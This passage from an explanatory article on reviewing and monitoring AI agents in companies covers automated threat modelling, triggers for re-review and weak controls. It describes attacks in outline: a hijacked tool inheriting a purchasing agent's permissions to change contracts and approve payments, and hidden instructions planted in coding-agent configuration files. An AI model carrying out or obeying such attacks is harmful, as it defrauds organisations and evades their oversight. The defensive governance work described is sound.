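*Big Cybersecurity Bet #4*, from the business file management company Box, describes an agent the company built to review designs before coding begins. The agent reads planning documents, diagrams, spreadsheets and chat threads, then drafts a STRIDE threat model with the trust boundaries, the most serious threats and suggested fixes. Coding agents then receive the results as constraints, and testing agents can check whether the fixes work.

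Box claims that this reduces days of work to minutes, but it gives no accuracy figures, and earlier tests of language models give reason for caution. Box also identifies one likely weakness in using a general-purpose model, which covers the standard threats but not a company's own rules about which systems to trust. Developers who get too many generic warnings learn to ignore them.

Automated review is probably still worthwhile, since many projects would otherwise get no review at all. It works best as a first pass that leaves people more time for hard decisions. A model can list the calendar agent's data flows in a minute, but a person still has to decide whether colleagues may learn that a private appointment exists.

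### What should trigger another review?

One of the six agencies' scenarios shows what can happen when an organisation checks an agent's permissions only at launch. The organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

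A fixed schedule would catch some of these problems, but an agent can change the day after its annual review. Iyer therefore suggests looking for changes directly instead of waiting for someone to report them. For the calendar agent, four kinds of change matter most:

| Change | Example | How to notice it | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can read email replies | Compare its tools with the approved list | The new data flow and the new pairs of tools |
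| New permission | `update_event` can change attendees | Compare its access rights with the register | Any control that relied on the old limit |
| New model | The provider replaces the model | Check the model's version | The test results, and any boundary that relied on the old model's lack of skill |
| New data source | The company starts accepting outside invitations | Ask whoever runs the calendar to report it | Who can now write text that the agent reads |

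The last change is the easiest to miss. Someone in the IT department can allow outside invitations by changing one setting in the calendar service. The agent's code, prompt, tools and permissions all stay the same, so software that monitors only the agent would not detect it. This is a practical reason to name an owner for the boundary between the two teams.

Changes to an agent's instructions can also matter. Narayanan and Nagaraj would store a hash (a short code that changes whenever the text does) of each system prompt and suspend an agent if its prompt no longer matches the stored hash. Anderson would require a security review for any change to the files that configure coding agents, because attackers have hidden instructions in such files.

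These checks have to run often enough to be useful. Narayanan and Nagaraj would compare the prompt with the approved version at every run for agents in the top tier, but only once a week for those in the lowest. With weekly checks, the calendar agent, at 1,000 clashes a day, could handle about 7,000 with an unapproved prompt before anyone noticed. Comparing two short codes takes almost no computing time, so there seems to be little reason to wait a week.

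Too many triggers can also weaken review. If correcting a spelling mistake suspends the agent, staff may start approving every change without reading it, just as users approve most of a coding agent's requests. A team could let small wording changes through after an automatic test and save human review for changes to what the agent can reach. Model updates are harder to sort this way because the provider may not explain what it changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend every affected agent until it passed its tests again, with no exceptions for the top two tiers. A company with dozens of agents on one model would need a plan for all of them stopping at once.

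### Compliance and lower risk

A register can be complete even if some of the controls in it are weak. Suppose two teams both record "the agent can't add attendees" as a control for the calendar agent. One team has removed the option from `update_event`, and the other has added an instruction to the system prompt. Both could pass an audit that checked only whether a control existed, but an attacker might still get the second agent to add attendees.

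A company can also improve its figures without changing any agent, because ARC lets each organisation set its own thresholds. If the company raised its likelihood threshold from 4 to 5, the calendar agent's line above would no longer require any controls, even though the outsider could still get into the private event.

There is little evidence yet that these systems prevent harm. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated ARC in practice, and Box warns that more reviews can simply mean more paperwork. Anderson argues the opposite, using an analysis of 5,600 public applications built by prompting AI, which found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and 400 exposed passwords or keys. Anderson says none of these applications had gone through a security process. That is a strong argument for requiring some kind of check, but without a similar group of reviewed applications, we can't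 tell how many of the flaws a review would have prevented.

A company could collect better evidence from its own agents. To check whether its records are accurate, it could pick some approved agents at random each month, rerun the tests required for their approval, and compare their actual permissions with those in the register. To learn whether reviews reduce harm, it could introduce them in some departments before others and compare incidents between the two groups. Serious leaks are rare, so it would also have to count near misses, such as emails to outsiders that the software blocked.
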